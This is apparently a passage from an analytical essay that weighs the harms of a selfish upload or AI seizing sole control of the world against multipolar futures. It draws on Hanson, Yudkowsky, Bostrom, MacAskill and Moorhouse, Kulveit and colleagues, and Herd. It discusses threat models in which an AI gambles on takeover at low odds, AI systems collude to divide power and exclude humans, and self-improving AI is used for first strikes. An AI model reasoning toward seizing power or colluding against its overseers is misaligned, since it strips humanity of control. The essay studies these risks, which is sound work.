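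Rivals who did find out could combine against the leader. Hanson's list includes social coordination to stop a few competitors from winning too much. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this, but says it depends on how well the others can monitor the leader and how quickly they can enforce a limit. Governments that take months to agree on sanctions would have trouble with an opponent who needed only a day to take over, but would do much better against one who needed five years. Being able to do it unacceptable damage would be enough, even if they were weaker.

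Hanson's greater worry is that people might bring about a struggle for domination by expecting one. If every group believes that the first to develop a technology will crush the rest, each will hoard its discoveries and prepare to strike. He would rather that companies sought profits and let themselves become dependent on one another, as most do now. Yudkowsky answers that this advice helps in only one of three possible situations:

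- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate the others, even if nobody shares technology.
- Progress is steeper, so one group will come to dominate if they don't share, but not if they do.
- A single discovery can give one group the option of taking over, even if everyone has shared everything up to that point.

Expectations can decide the outcome only in the second situation. Yudkowsky thinks that nanotechnology probably belongs there and that AI belongs in the third. To show why an AI that could take over would do so, he supposes that sharing and trading would be worth 10 units to it and taking over the universe 1,000. If failure were worth nothing, the AI would then gamble on a takeover at any chance of success above 1 per cent. But these values are his assumption, and they fit an agent that always wants more resources. A person who was already very rich might see little to gain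 from owning the rest of the universe, and would want far better odds.

Past economic revolutions support Hanson's view. Farmers displaced hunters and industrial societies displaced farming ones, but neither change left one person or small team in control of the world. Yudkowsky prefers an older precedent, the rise of the human brain, which gave one species power over all the others. But no individual human took over, and humans have been in conflict with one another throughout their history. The precedent would suggest a single ruler only if that ruler's copies behaved like parts of one person.

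Even if Hanson is right, humans might lose power. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson still doubts "foom" but predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth, and that the planet's future rulers are unlikely to be very similar to us. Yudkowsky suggests that several AI systems could develop together, trade their improvements and divide everything among themselves without caring about humanity, which would leave humans with no share of power.

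### Whether anyone would choose the future

A world with many powers might also develop in a way that none of them wanted. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an *evolutionary future* as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Agriculture spread in this way. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, and larger populations tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without anyone deciding that humanity should farm.

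Competition among digital minds could work the same way, and much faster. Minds that enjoyed their work more, or feared failure more, might get more of the available computers. After many rounds of copying, the minds in charge could have goals that their first owners would have rejected. Assadi argues that preventing this requires at least one of the following: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

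A world government could forbid practices that people dislike but that give a competitive advantage. Countries might form such a government voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and that another acceleration might carry a country starting at 15 per cent much further, unless others accelerated at the same time. A change in weapons could also allow conquest, even with no change in wealth. If one nuclear power suddenly learned to block missiles, it might defeat everyone else. A sole ruler would also count as a world government here. One selfish upload with a secure hold on the world could choose the future, and nobody else would have a say.

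Coordination could do the same job without a central power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers watched each other and enforced the rules themselves.

States find this harder, even when they are rational and an agreement would benefit both sides. One obstacle is that a country may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing secrets that would weaken it, as when it tries to show that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Another is that a country may be unable to commit itself to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving it 60 per cent of what is in dispute. But those gains would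 make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from trying to take the rest later. An upload with a growing lead would have the same difficulty, because its rivals would have little reason to trust a promise that it could soon break without consequences.

Technology might help with both obstacles. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader was, and rivals might jointly build machines that enforced a treaty automatically, if they could be sure that neither side had sabotaged them. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had secretly kept. Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will coordinate easily by showing each other their code, as many futurists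 expect. If they resemble today's systems, their code may be little easier for them to read than our brains are for us.

If defence were strong enough for every group to hold what it had, however fast its neighbours grew, each could ignore the competition and live as it pleased. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farming societies had no ships that could reach them. Defence this strong would also make the upload's takeover impossible, since no lead would be large enough for conquest. It is the only one of Assadi's three conditions that lets many separate groups choose their own futures without agreeing with each other. Nobody knows whether technology will favour defence in the long run, and groups might have to compete hard for a very long time before they were safe.

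Assadi uses the three conditions to find a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

The product of the three factors is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Factors of 50, 60 and 70 per cent would give a minimum of 21 per cent. If the three factors were equal, each would have to be about 21 per cent or less to bring the minimum below 1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. The result also has to be lowered to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first.

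If nobody takes over and no other safeguard exists, people keep their independence but lose control of where the world is going. The formula matters for the upload scenario because people often see the absence of a takeover as good news.

### One world order without one ruler

Bostrom gives several reasons for his singleton hypothesis, the view that a singleton will probably form. The first is that people have historically organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and the next step would be a single order for the whole world.

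The trend is real, but Assadi points out that it has never produced a state that ruled the whole world. Groups have competed throughout history. Even a world government might not last, and if one broke up after a million years, competition could still shape nearly everything that came later.

Bostrom also expects technologies such as better surveillance, lie detection, mind control and AI to make a singleton easier to form. He allows that cryptography could make it harder, at least for orders that depend on strong central control. Demand for a singleton might grow if the dangers of a divided world became more obvious. A catastrophe could speed this up; the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. One group might also gain a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up.

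Only the last of these reasons describes anything like the upload's takeover. The historical trend and the demand for coordination lead more naturally to institutions with many members. A parliament or a dictator could use surveillance. Bostrom even counts as a singleton a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values, although nobody gives orders to anyone else. He also describes a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and a few other minimal services, and that inhabitants hardly notice in daily life.

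A sufficiently strong treaty among the great powers would also be a singleton, though its members might disagree about almost everything else. A world democracy could even replace its leaders at the next election. Anyone who thinks a singleton likely therefore still has to ask how likely it is that one agent would control it:

P(sole ruler) = P(singleton) × P(one agent controls it, given a singleton)

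Someone who gave the first factor 60 per cent and the second 10 per cent would put the chance of a sole ruler at 6 per cent. If half of possible sole rulers were selfish, the chance of a selfish one would be 3 per cent. Bostrom gives no figure for the second factor, and his belief that a singleton is more likely than not is compatible with almost any value for it.

The same event can also push the two factors in opposite directions. If governments agreed to inspect every large computer for unlicensed uploads, a singleton would become more likely, but a single upload would find it much harder to take over from outside. The danger would then come from whoever ran the inspections. A person who gained control of the inspection system wouldn't have to defeat the world's governments one by one, because those governments would already have given the system power over them all.

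## The view that a self-interested sole ruler would waste most of the future

A selfish ruler who owned everything could keep ten billion subjects healthy, rich and safe using a share of his resources too small for him to notice, and many people alive today would gladly live in such a world. Those who think the takeover would still be a disaster usually argue that a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies could create so much value that a pleasant world would amount to only a tiny fraction of it. A ruler who cared mainly about himself would have no reason to look for the rest.

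The philosopher William MacAskill gives the fullest argument of this kind in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. He wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse. *No Easy Eutopia* is about how hard it would be to reach a very good future, and *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is about whether people would reach it anyway. Both essays are about the future in general, so applying them to a selfish ruler takes further steps.

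### What a pleasant world could be missing

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare each future with the *best feasible future*, which is roughly one that goes better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go for civilisation. They give it a value of 1 and extinction 0. A *mostly-great future* is worth at least 0.5, and a near-best future, or *eutopia*, at least 0.9.

On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, gambles define the values in between. If a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than the certainty of some other future, that other future is worth less than 0.5. Valuing a ruler's pleasant world at 0.01 therefore implies that it would be worse than a 2 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 98 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would instinctively reject that claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their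 view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that a gamble can be better than a safe option even if it wouldn't be right for anyone to take it.

The test case for this view is a world called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. A generous ruler could provide nearly all of this, as long as nobody used their freedom to remove him from power.

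The world under a self-interested sole ruler might be too small, since a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than one solar system of them. That world might also contain the wrong sort of lives. If conscious experience is all that matters, people who spend their time on friendship, art and learning waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But a universe of blissful machines without friendship or learning would be almost worthless if those things matter in themselves. Digital minds might also greatly outnumber biological people, and a ruler who treated them as software could leave them much worse off than they might have been, even if they never suffered.

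People living in these worlds might never notice anything wrong. Nobody would miss the people who could have lived in a galaxy that stayed empty, and engineers could design digital workers to enjoy their servitude. As Forethought notes, many past wrongs ended because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens and people who never come to exist can't do that. Even those who could strike would achieve little against a ruler with obedient machines, and he could alter his subjects until they were content with whatever he gave them.

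One failure can do this much damage if value works like a product rather than a sum. Suppose that the value of the future depends on five things, such as its size, its people's happiness, their freedom, their variety and the treatment of digital minds, and that each gets a score from 0 to 1. If civilisation gets half marks on all five:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

The average of the same scores would be 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version in which each score is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected product is again about 0.03, and half of all futures come out below 0.01. A single very low score is enough to make the product very low. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 and 0.03 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. A self-interested ruler would probably score well on whatever affected him and badly on some things that didn't.

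The estimated loss depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows how to count. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a commentary on the series, extends the model to hundreds of factors and suggests that the average future might then have about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. The model also assumes that the scores are independent, but a civilisation that thinks carefully about one moral question will probably think carefully about others, which would make very good futures more common than the model implies. Multiplying scores also suits some goods better than others. A world of happy, free people who were all much alike might be disappointing, but it is hard to believe it would be worth almost nothing.

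### Whether value has an upper limit

The size of the loss also depends on whether there is a limit to how good the future can be. An *unbounded* theory of value sets no limit, and in its most plausible form value is linear in resources, so twice as many equally good lives are always twice as good. On a *bounded* theory, each addition matters less than the one before, and total value never exceeds a ceiling.

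MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is linear, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, and a ruler who stayed in the solar system would achieve far less. Expanding further wouldn't be enough either, because they expect the best uses of matter and energy to be many times better than ordinary good ones, much as a few cities are far larger than all the rest. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is weak evidence about what other kinds of mind might feel. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a ruler would have to put most of the reachable universe to almost exactly the right use, which he would be very unlikely to do by accident.

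If value has a ceiling and common-sense utopia is already most of the way to it, a kindly ruler loses little by ignoring everything beyond the solar system. This holds only if the ceiling applies to the difference that our own civilisation makes. If it applies instead to the total value of the universe, which is enormous and may contain a great many other civilisations, whatever happens here changes that total only slightly. A short enough stretch of a curve is nearly a straight line, so value would still be linear in practice.

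Even then, the result depends on how good and bad things combine. Let *g* be the amount of good, *b* the amount of bad, and *v* a function that levels off as the good increases:

Counted separately: v(g) + v(−b)

Combined first: v(g − b)

Suppose that civilisation spreads across all 10²² stars within reach, and everything in it is good except for one star system's worth of suffering. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the total is valued, one part in 10²² makes almost no difference. If good and bad are valued separately, the suffering counts in full, while the extra good adds little because the value of good has already levelled off. If one star system of happiness provides at least half of the maximum possible value, and suffering weighs as much as happiness, then one star system of suffering takes away at least half of the achievable value.

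| Theory of value | A ruler who keeps one solar system pleasant and leaves the rest empty | A ruler who fills the reachable universe with good lives, apart from one star system of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | Almost all value lost | Depends on how close those lives come to the best possible |
| Ceiling on our civilisation's difference, good and bad counted separately | Mostly great | Less than half achieved |
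| The same ceiling, good and bad combined first | Mostly great | Mostly great |

Both rulers do well only on the theory in the bottom row, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find implausible. On that theory, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled some number of galaxies of happiness, adding one pleasant solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. But the theory in the middle row also gives some support to defenders of a kindly ruler. If any large amount of suffering is ruinous, a ruler who kept civilisation small and orderly would do better than one who let it spread and couldn't prevent every cruelty.

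Someone who isn't sure which theory is right might average a future's scores across the theories. In the paper's example, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded theory and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. With equal confidence in all three, the average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia would count as mostly great. The paper rejects this method because it treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its previous weight, which seems absurd.

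The methods that MacAskill and Moorhouse find more plausible give the unbounded theory more influence, though they call such comparisons very thorny and draw no strong conclusion. This matters because someone who is fairly confident that value is bounded could accept the rest of the argument and still think that a pleasant dictatorship would lose only a modest amount of value, however unjust it was.

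### How much there is to lose

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him close to 10 per cent, and after analysing them further he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. In his summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he adds the "big caveat" that he is leaving aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

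These figures are one philosopher's judgement, not a calculation. They also average over many possible futures, so they don't measure how well a selfish ruler would do. But they help to show how much a takeover would lose. Suppose that the future without a takeover has an expected value of 7.5 per cent of the best possible future, and that the ruler's world would achieve 0.5 per cent. The ruler would waste 99.5 per cent of what was possible, but the takeover would lose only 7 percentage points of expected value. That is still nearly as bad as extinction, which would lose all 7.5. If the ruler's world achieved 5 per cent instead, the takeover would lose only a third as much as extinction. Comparing the ruler's world with the best possible future therefore greatly exaggerates the loss caused by the takeover.

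### Pleasant catastrophes and worlds worse than nothing

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers lost potential as well as extinction, so if value is linear, a future could be wonderful by ordinary standards and still be an existential catastrophe. For example, a ruler might give everyone on Earth a long, good life, generation after generation, but forbid anyone to settle other stars because he feared distant rivals. On the linear theory, he would have prevented nearly all the value the future could have held, and extinction would have been only slightly worse. The loss doesn't require a selfish ruler, since a decent government that cared only about its own citizens might make the same choice.

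Many people will see this as a fault in the definition. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk unnecessarily high, because disasters that cause mass suffering don't qualify if humanity survives and recovers. The term is easy to misread, since it leaves out a genocide and includes a golden age. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that measuring every future against the best one can make good futures sound barren. A world with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be vastly better than today's, with real joy and discovery.

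In the worst case that Bostrom mentions, the upload's world is worse than worthless, so extinction would have been better. A ruler could bring this about without being a sadist. If he used enough digital servants who suffered, the result would have negative value under almost any moral theory.

The harder case is an upload that uses happy, short-lived copies of itself to do its work, as in Shulman's superorganism. Some philosophers hold that a life makes the world better only if its total wellbeing is above a certain positive level, and makes the world worse if it falls below that level. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on such a view, a future full of happy but very brief lives might have negative value. The value of the upload's future would then depend largely on whether each copy had a short life of its own or was a brief part of the upload's life that the upload later forgot.

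The amount of suffering needed to push a world below zero depends on how heavily suffering counts. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that it should get somewhere between 4 and 10 times the weight of happiness. Suppose that the ruler spent a tenth of his resources on minds that suffered as intensely as the others flourished. At a weight of 10, the world would be worse than an empty one:

90 − (10 × 10) = −10

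At a weight of 4, it would still be 50, which is clearly positive. *Better Futures* does not examine such worlds in depth. Moorhouse explains in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

### Why one ruler could be worse than many

So far, the argument counts against any future in which nobody aims at what is best, whether it has one selfish ruler or many. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that self-interest alone would be enough. It can benefit others, as when Adam Smith's baker feeds his customers because he wants their money, and such exchanges have made the world much richer than anyone intended. But people who want good lives for themselves may not want to create more good lives, and may create bad ones if that is useful to them. A ruler whose machines do all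 the work would also lack the baker's reason to serve other people.

The case for preferring many holders of power rests on *moral trade*, an exchange between parties with different values that leaves each better off by its own values. Forethought compares it to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns only a small part of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners care less about them than he does. People who care about the distant future might acquire galaxies in the same way. If most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way, and a small minority wants to fill other galaxies with happy lives, one agreement can give both groups nearly everything they want. Advanced AI might help by making contracts impossible to break and finding deals that nobody had thought of.

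Selfish owners would be good partners for such a deal, since they would sell whatever they didn't care about for very little, but the buyers must have something to offer in return. After a takeover, the ruler owns everything. People with better values have nothing he needs, so they would have to hope that he gave them the galaxies he had no use for.

Forethought therefore counts concentrated power among the main obstacles to reaching a mostly-great future through trade, because the right values are less likely to be present among a few people than among many. The difference can be large. Suppose that each holder of power has a 1 per cent chance of having good values, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

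One ruler: 1 per cent

A hundred holders: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If value is linear in resources, each of the hundred holders owns 1 per cent of them and nobody trades, the plural outcome has the same expected value as the single ruler, not 63 times more. With one ruler, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the resources serve good ends. With a hundred holders, an average of one has good values, and that one controls 1 per cent of the resources. Dividing power makes it more likely that some resources serve good ends, but the share that does is likely to be small.

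Concentrating power loses the most expected value when a small share of resources is enough to achieve much of the possible value. If 1 per cent of the resources could achieve 90 per cent of the possible value, as it might on a bounded theory, the plural outcome would have an expected value of about 57 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the single ruler. Trade can also make a small share enough. If anyone with good values could bargain a 1 per cent share into 30 per cent of the possible value, the plural outcome would have an expected value of about 19 per cent.

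Gains that large are far from certain. *Convergence and Compromise* expresses doubt that groups with linear preferences could gain much from each other, because each would want as many galaxies as possible for its own narrow purpose. Two groups that worship different gods, for example, each have more to gain from a deal with environmentalists than from a deal with each other, even though the two may look similar.

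They also guess roughly that if 1 person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about 10 in N of the people with linear preferences of any kind. If N is 1,000, everyone starts with equal wealth, and people without linear preferences sell their distant galaxies cheaply, the altruists' share of those galaxies would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. On a linear theory, the future would still be nowhere near mostly great.

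The 63 per cent also depends on the holders being independent. If the hundred powers were copies of ten people, and each person's copies shared the same values, the figure would fall to about 10 per cent. It would fall to 1 per cent if they were all copies of one upload. Hanson's market, in which the copies of a few dozen people do almost every job, might therefore contain much less moral variety than its size suggests. The example also gives the ruler the same chance of good values as everyone else, but a ruler who is selfish by assumption has no such chance unless power changes him. MacAskill reports in Forethought's summary that a surprising number of people think a single ruler would have quite a good chance of producing a near-best future, which would require that kind of change.

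Shared power does not guarantee that people will be free to trade, either. A majority could ban something that a minority values very highly, as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. Even so, Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that concentrating power looks bad both for reaching the best futures and for making ordinary ones somewhat better.

### How threats could destroy the gains from trade

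People who can bargain can also threaten each other, and a sole ruler would have no rivals to bargain with or threaten. In Forethought's example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She tells him that she will mistreat many of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he agrees, the resources go to purposes he thinks worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she causes what he most wanted to prevent. Either way, Bob would think the world better if Alice had never been in it. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, in which case extortion would steadily move resources away from them.

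Even a few threats could do great harm if rivals carried them out. Suppose that threats consume 1 per cent of all resources, that they are as harmful as possible, and that the other 99 per cent does as much good as possible. The value of the future, as a percentage of the best, would be:

Suffering weighs the same as happiness: 99 − 1 = 98

Suffering weighs 10 times as much: 99 − 10 = 89

Suffering weighs 100 times as much: 99 − 100 = −1

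The first two results look tolerable only because the other 99 per cent of resources does so much good. MacAskill expects a future closer to 7.5 per cent as good as the best, before accounting for astronomical suffering. At a weight of 10, the same threats would then outweigh all the good, since 7.5 − 10 = −2.5.

Laws against extortion might help, but it is hard to say exactly what they should forbid. If Bob asks Alice for money and tells her truthfully that he will be sad without it, he puts pressure on her without breaking any law. Powerful groups with different values might not agree on what to forbid, or might not keep to an agreement if they reached one. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats closely. Few people have published on the subject, partly because researchers worry that spreading the idea could make threats more common.

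If rivals did spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats, then according to the paper a mostly-great future would be likely only if the last theory in the table were correct and suffering didn't weigh much more than happiness. The paper also argues that trade could produce a mostly-great future on every theory it considers except the linear ones, if someone found a way to prevent threats. The advantage of many powers over one therefore depends on whether they can stop threatening each other. A selfish ruler with a secure hold on the world might waste nearly all of it, but he would have nobody to extort, and any suffering he created would come from his own cruelty or neglect. Rival powers that carried out their threats could create a great deal of suffering that all of them would have preferred to avoid.

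## The view that one ruler would do better than many rivals

Extortion is only one way independent powers could bring about a future that none of them wanted. Even if they never threatened each other, they might have to give up what they valued to keep pace, waste the resources they were competing for, or attack first for fear that somebody else would. A sole ruler with a secure hold on the world would face none of these pressures. This argument for one ruler is mostly an argument against competition, so it doesn't depend on the ruler being especially good.

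### Competition that removes what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways free competition among uploads could end in disaster while wealth and technology kept growing.

He calls the first "the mindless outsourcers". Engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules, such as those for language or arithmetic, and to connect modules that came from different people. An upload can then rent a better arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts, another to write its letters, and eventually one that reads its goals and runs its life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose ground over time. The winners could be clusters of modules more intricate than any brain, yet with no more consciousness of their own than a company has, and nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth.

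In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, art and friendship disappear because using that time to increase output, even by a tiny amount, gives a competitive advantage.

Bostrom doesn't claim that either of these will happen. Modules might work well together only in bundles much like a human mind. But people enjoy play and friendship because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and he sees no strong reason to think that they will always be useful in this way. Play might survive as display, much as a peacock's tail advertises its owner's health. He doubts this too, since uploads that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an upload that wanted to prove its abilities could hire an auditor to inspect it. Some displays are also worth little in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which rival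 Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth.

Even a slightly slower growth rate, if it lasts, can shrink a group's share of total wealth to almost nothing. Suppose two equally rich groups of uploads compete. One spends everything on growth and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on pleasure and grows by 9 per cent. The second group's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent after one century and about 1 per cent after five centuries. The second group is still far richer than when it started, and it may never lose anything it owns. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the first group has taken nearly all the resources that could have gone to better uses.

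People who valued consciousness and leisure could pay to preserve them, but he gives three reasons why a free market might not be enough. The more productive uploads might become strong enough to rob the others or rewrite the laws. Values might also change over many generations of copying. And if a million people want conscious beings to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay. Banning the dangerous types would fail, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves as often as they could.

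That leaves taxes on outsourcing and subsidies for minds that enjoy their lives. A country that adopted these policies alone would grow more slowly, and other countries would overtake it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution in this way.

His conclusion doesn't favour a sole ruler over any other kind of singleton, and he warns that creating one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. A selfish ruler would probably protect his own consciousness and pleasures, but he might still fill the world with mindless machines or joyless workers if they were useful to him. Unlike competing rivals, the ruler could stop doing this without falling behind anyone.

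### A race that burns what it is meant to win

The same pressure could follow civilisation into space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists who travel from star to star, where nobody can enforce a claim to a place before reaching it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches probes to found new ones. How well it does depends on a simple ratio:

G = N / A

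Here N is the number of probes that a colony launches, and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey. If G were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could leave slightly earlier with fewer probes and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1. At that point, a colony that launches a million probes has one successor on average, and the resources it used on the other probes are lost.

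Colonists who fell behind would spend their resources on catching up if they still had their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In the model, the trunks represent resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most starlight and much of the matter in stars. A second, slower wave of colonists might later use what was left.

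The selection in this model takes many generations, and there might not be that many. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers probes that fly directly to distant galaxies, which would leave evolution much less time to work. He assumes a civilisation that can convert matter perfectly into energy. If it makes a share *f* of its available mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is:

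v/c = √(1 − f²)

Turning 60 per cent of the mass into probes and burning the other 40 per cent would accelerate the probes to 80 per cent of the speed of light. A civilisation with no rivals would need far less mass, since Sandberg and a colleague found in earlier work that a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to reach every accessible galaxy.

In his simplest case, two groups start from the same place at the same time, and the richer one wins everything because it sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its extra resources to make them faster. If two powers shared control of Earth, with 51 and 49 per cent of the resources, the first would then take all of space. The weaker power could try to avoid this by secretly sending fewer, faster probes, and its disadvantage would disappear if both sides reached a physical speed limit, such as the speed at which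 collisions with dust destroy a probe.

One good reply to the most pessimistic version of this argument is that a group wanting to fill galaxies with happy lives could race as hard as its rivals and create those lives afterwards. Its probes would have to carry guidance software and star maps anyway, so an instruction to create the lives later would add almost nothing to their mass. If it slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts the most distant galaxies out of reach. The loss would then be the resources the racers burned on the way and those that went to rivals with worse aims.

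A treaty could avoid much of that loss, and there might be time to agree on one. Sandberg calculates that before a journey of a billion light-years, waiting a year makes sense if it raises the travel speed by even about a billionth of the speed of light, so a group that expects better technology has little reason to rush. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A sole ruler wouldn't need a treaty. Unless he feared aliens, he could leave distant galaxies alone, and a wiser successor could still use most of them.

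### Losing influence without a takeover

Both of those dangers lie far in the future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could deprive humanity of control much sooner, through ordinary improvements in AI and without anyone trying to seize power.

They think that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of the economy, so most production is by people and for people. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produced.

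This can happen without anyone intending it. A company whose managers check every AI decision will lose business to one whose managers don't. Students have less reason to spend years learning a profession that AI may soon take over, which makes people even less able to compete. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Those companies can use their growing wealth to change the laws and public attitudes that might have held them back.

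In the milder outcome, people stay rich through shares or government payments but control less and less of what happens. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into vast computing projects that serve no human purpose. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford the necessities of life. This could happen even if every system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent the process, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

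The argument is about incentives and includes no estimate of how likely the outcome is. It also depends on people losing their influence step by step without using their votes and property to stop the process while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues answer that losses in one area weaken resistance in the others, which is believable but hard to test in advance.

Under a sole ruler with obedient machines, everyone else would lose their influence at once instead of gradually. But with no rivals, the ruler could easily be kind to them. A company or state that supported people who did no work might lose to one that didn't, even if its leaders cared about those people.

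### When the first to attack wins

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend), worries about a faster disaster. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he supposes that AI obeys its owners and that more and more people own AI capable of improving itself. Any owner could tell their AI to hide, make itself smarter and invent new weapons. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but with many players and only one round. In repeated rounds players can punish a betrayal, but the victims of a successful takeover couldn't retaliate. If decent owners waited in hope of peace while a vicious one attacked, the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

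If striking first works so well, though, the first group with such AI could presumably stop anyone else from getting it. After discussing the post with readers, Herd came to expect that the leaders would probably try this, even if it was risky. On that view, power would be shared only briefly.

In 2026 Herd used the same reasoning to compare one ruler with many. People often hope that widely shared AI would protect them from tyranny, as some Americans hope private guns do. He thinks the comparison fails because a gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while the owner of a self-improving AI could use it to develop far more. Nuclear deterrence may also be a poor guide, since it relies on each side knowing roughly what the other can do, and new inventions would keep changing what each side can do.

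To make widely shared AI safe, someone would have to stop every owner from secretly building superweapons or better AI. As computers and factories became smaller and more efficient, this would require increasingly close surveillance, including underground and in space. As with inspections for unlicensed uploads, whoever ran the system could end up with the power that sharing was meant to divide.

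Dividing power among a hundred holders raises the chance of including a good one, who could achieve a lot through trade, but also the chance of including a bad one, who could ruin everything. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being vicious enough to attack, the chance that at least one is vicious is again 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single ruler. But if the other holders could defeat 99 of every 100 attacks, the chance of disaster would fall to about 1 per cent, no higher than under one ruler.

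### What Herd means by a good outcome

Herd estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance that one person with secure control of superintelligent AI would produce a good or very good future, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance that they would produce a very bad one. He says that his uncertainty is large and that he could find almost no earlier analysis of the question. His estimates rely on his belief that secure power tends to improve the person who holds it.

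He would prefer to slow down or pause the development of such AI, and he doesn't recommend a dictatorship, which he considers at most the best of several bad options. He thinks that sharing today's AI widely probably makes the world safer. He worries about sharing more powerful systems partly because every additional project is another chance for somebody to build AI that doesn't obey anyone. Without that risk, he would be undecided between one ruler and many.

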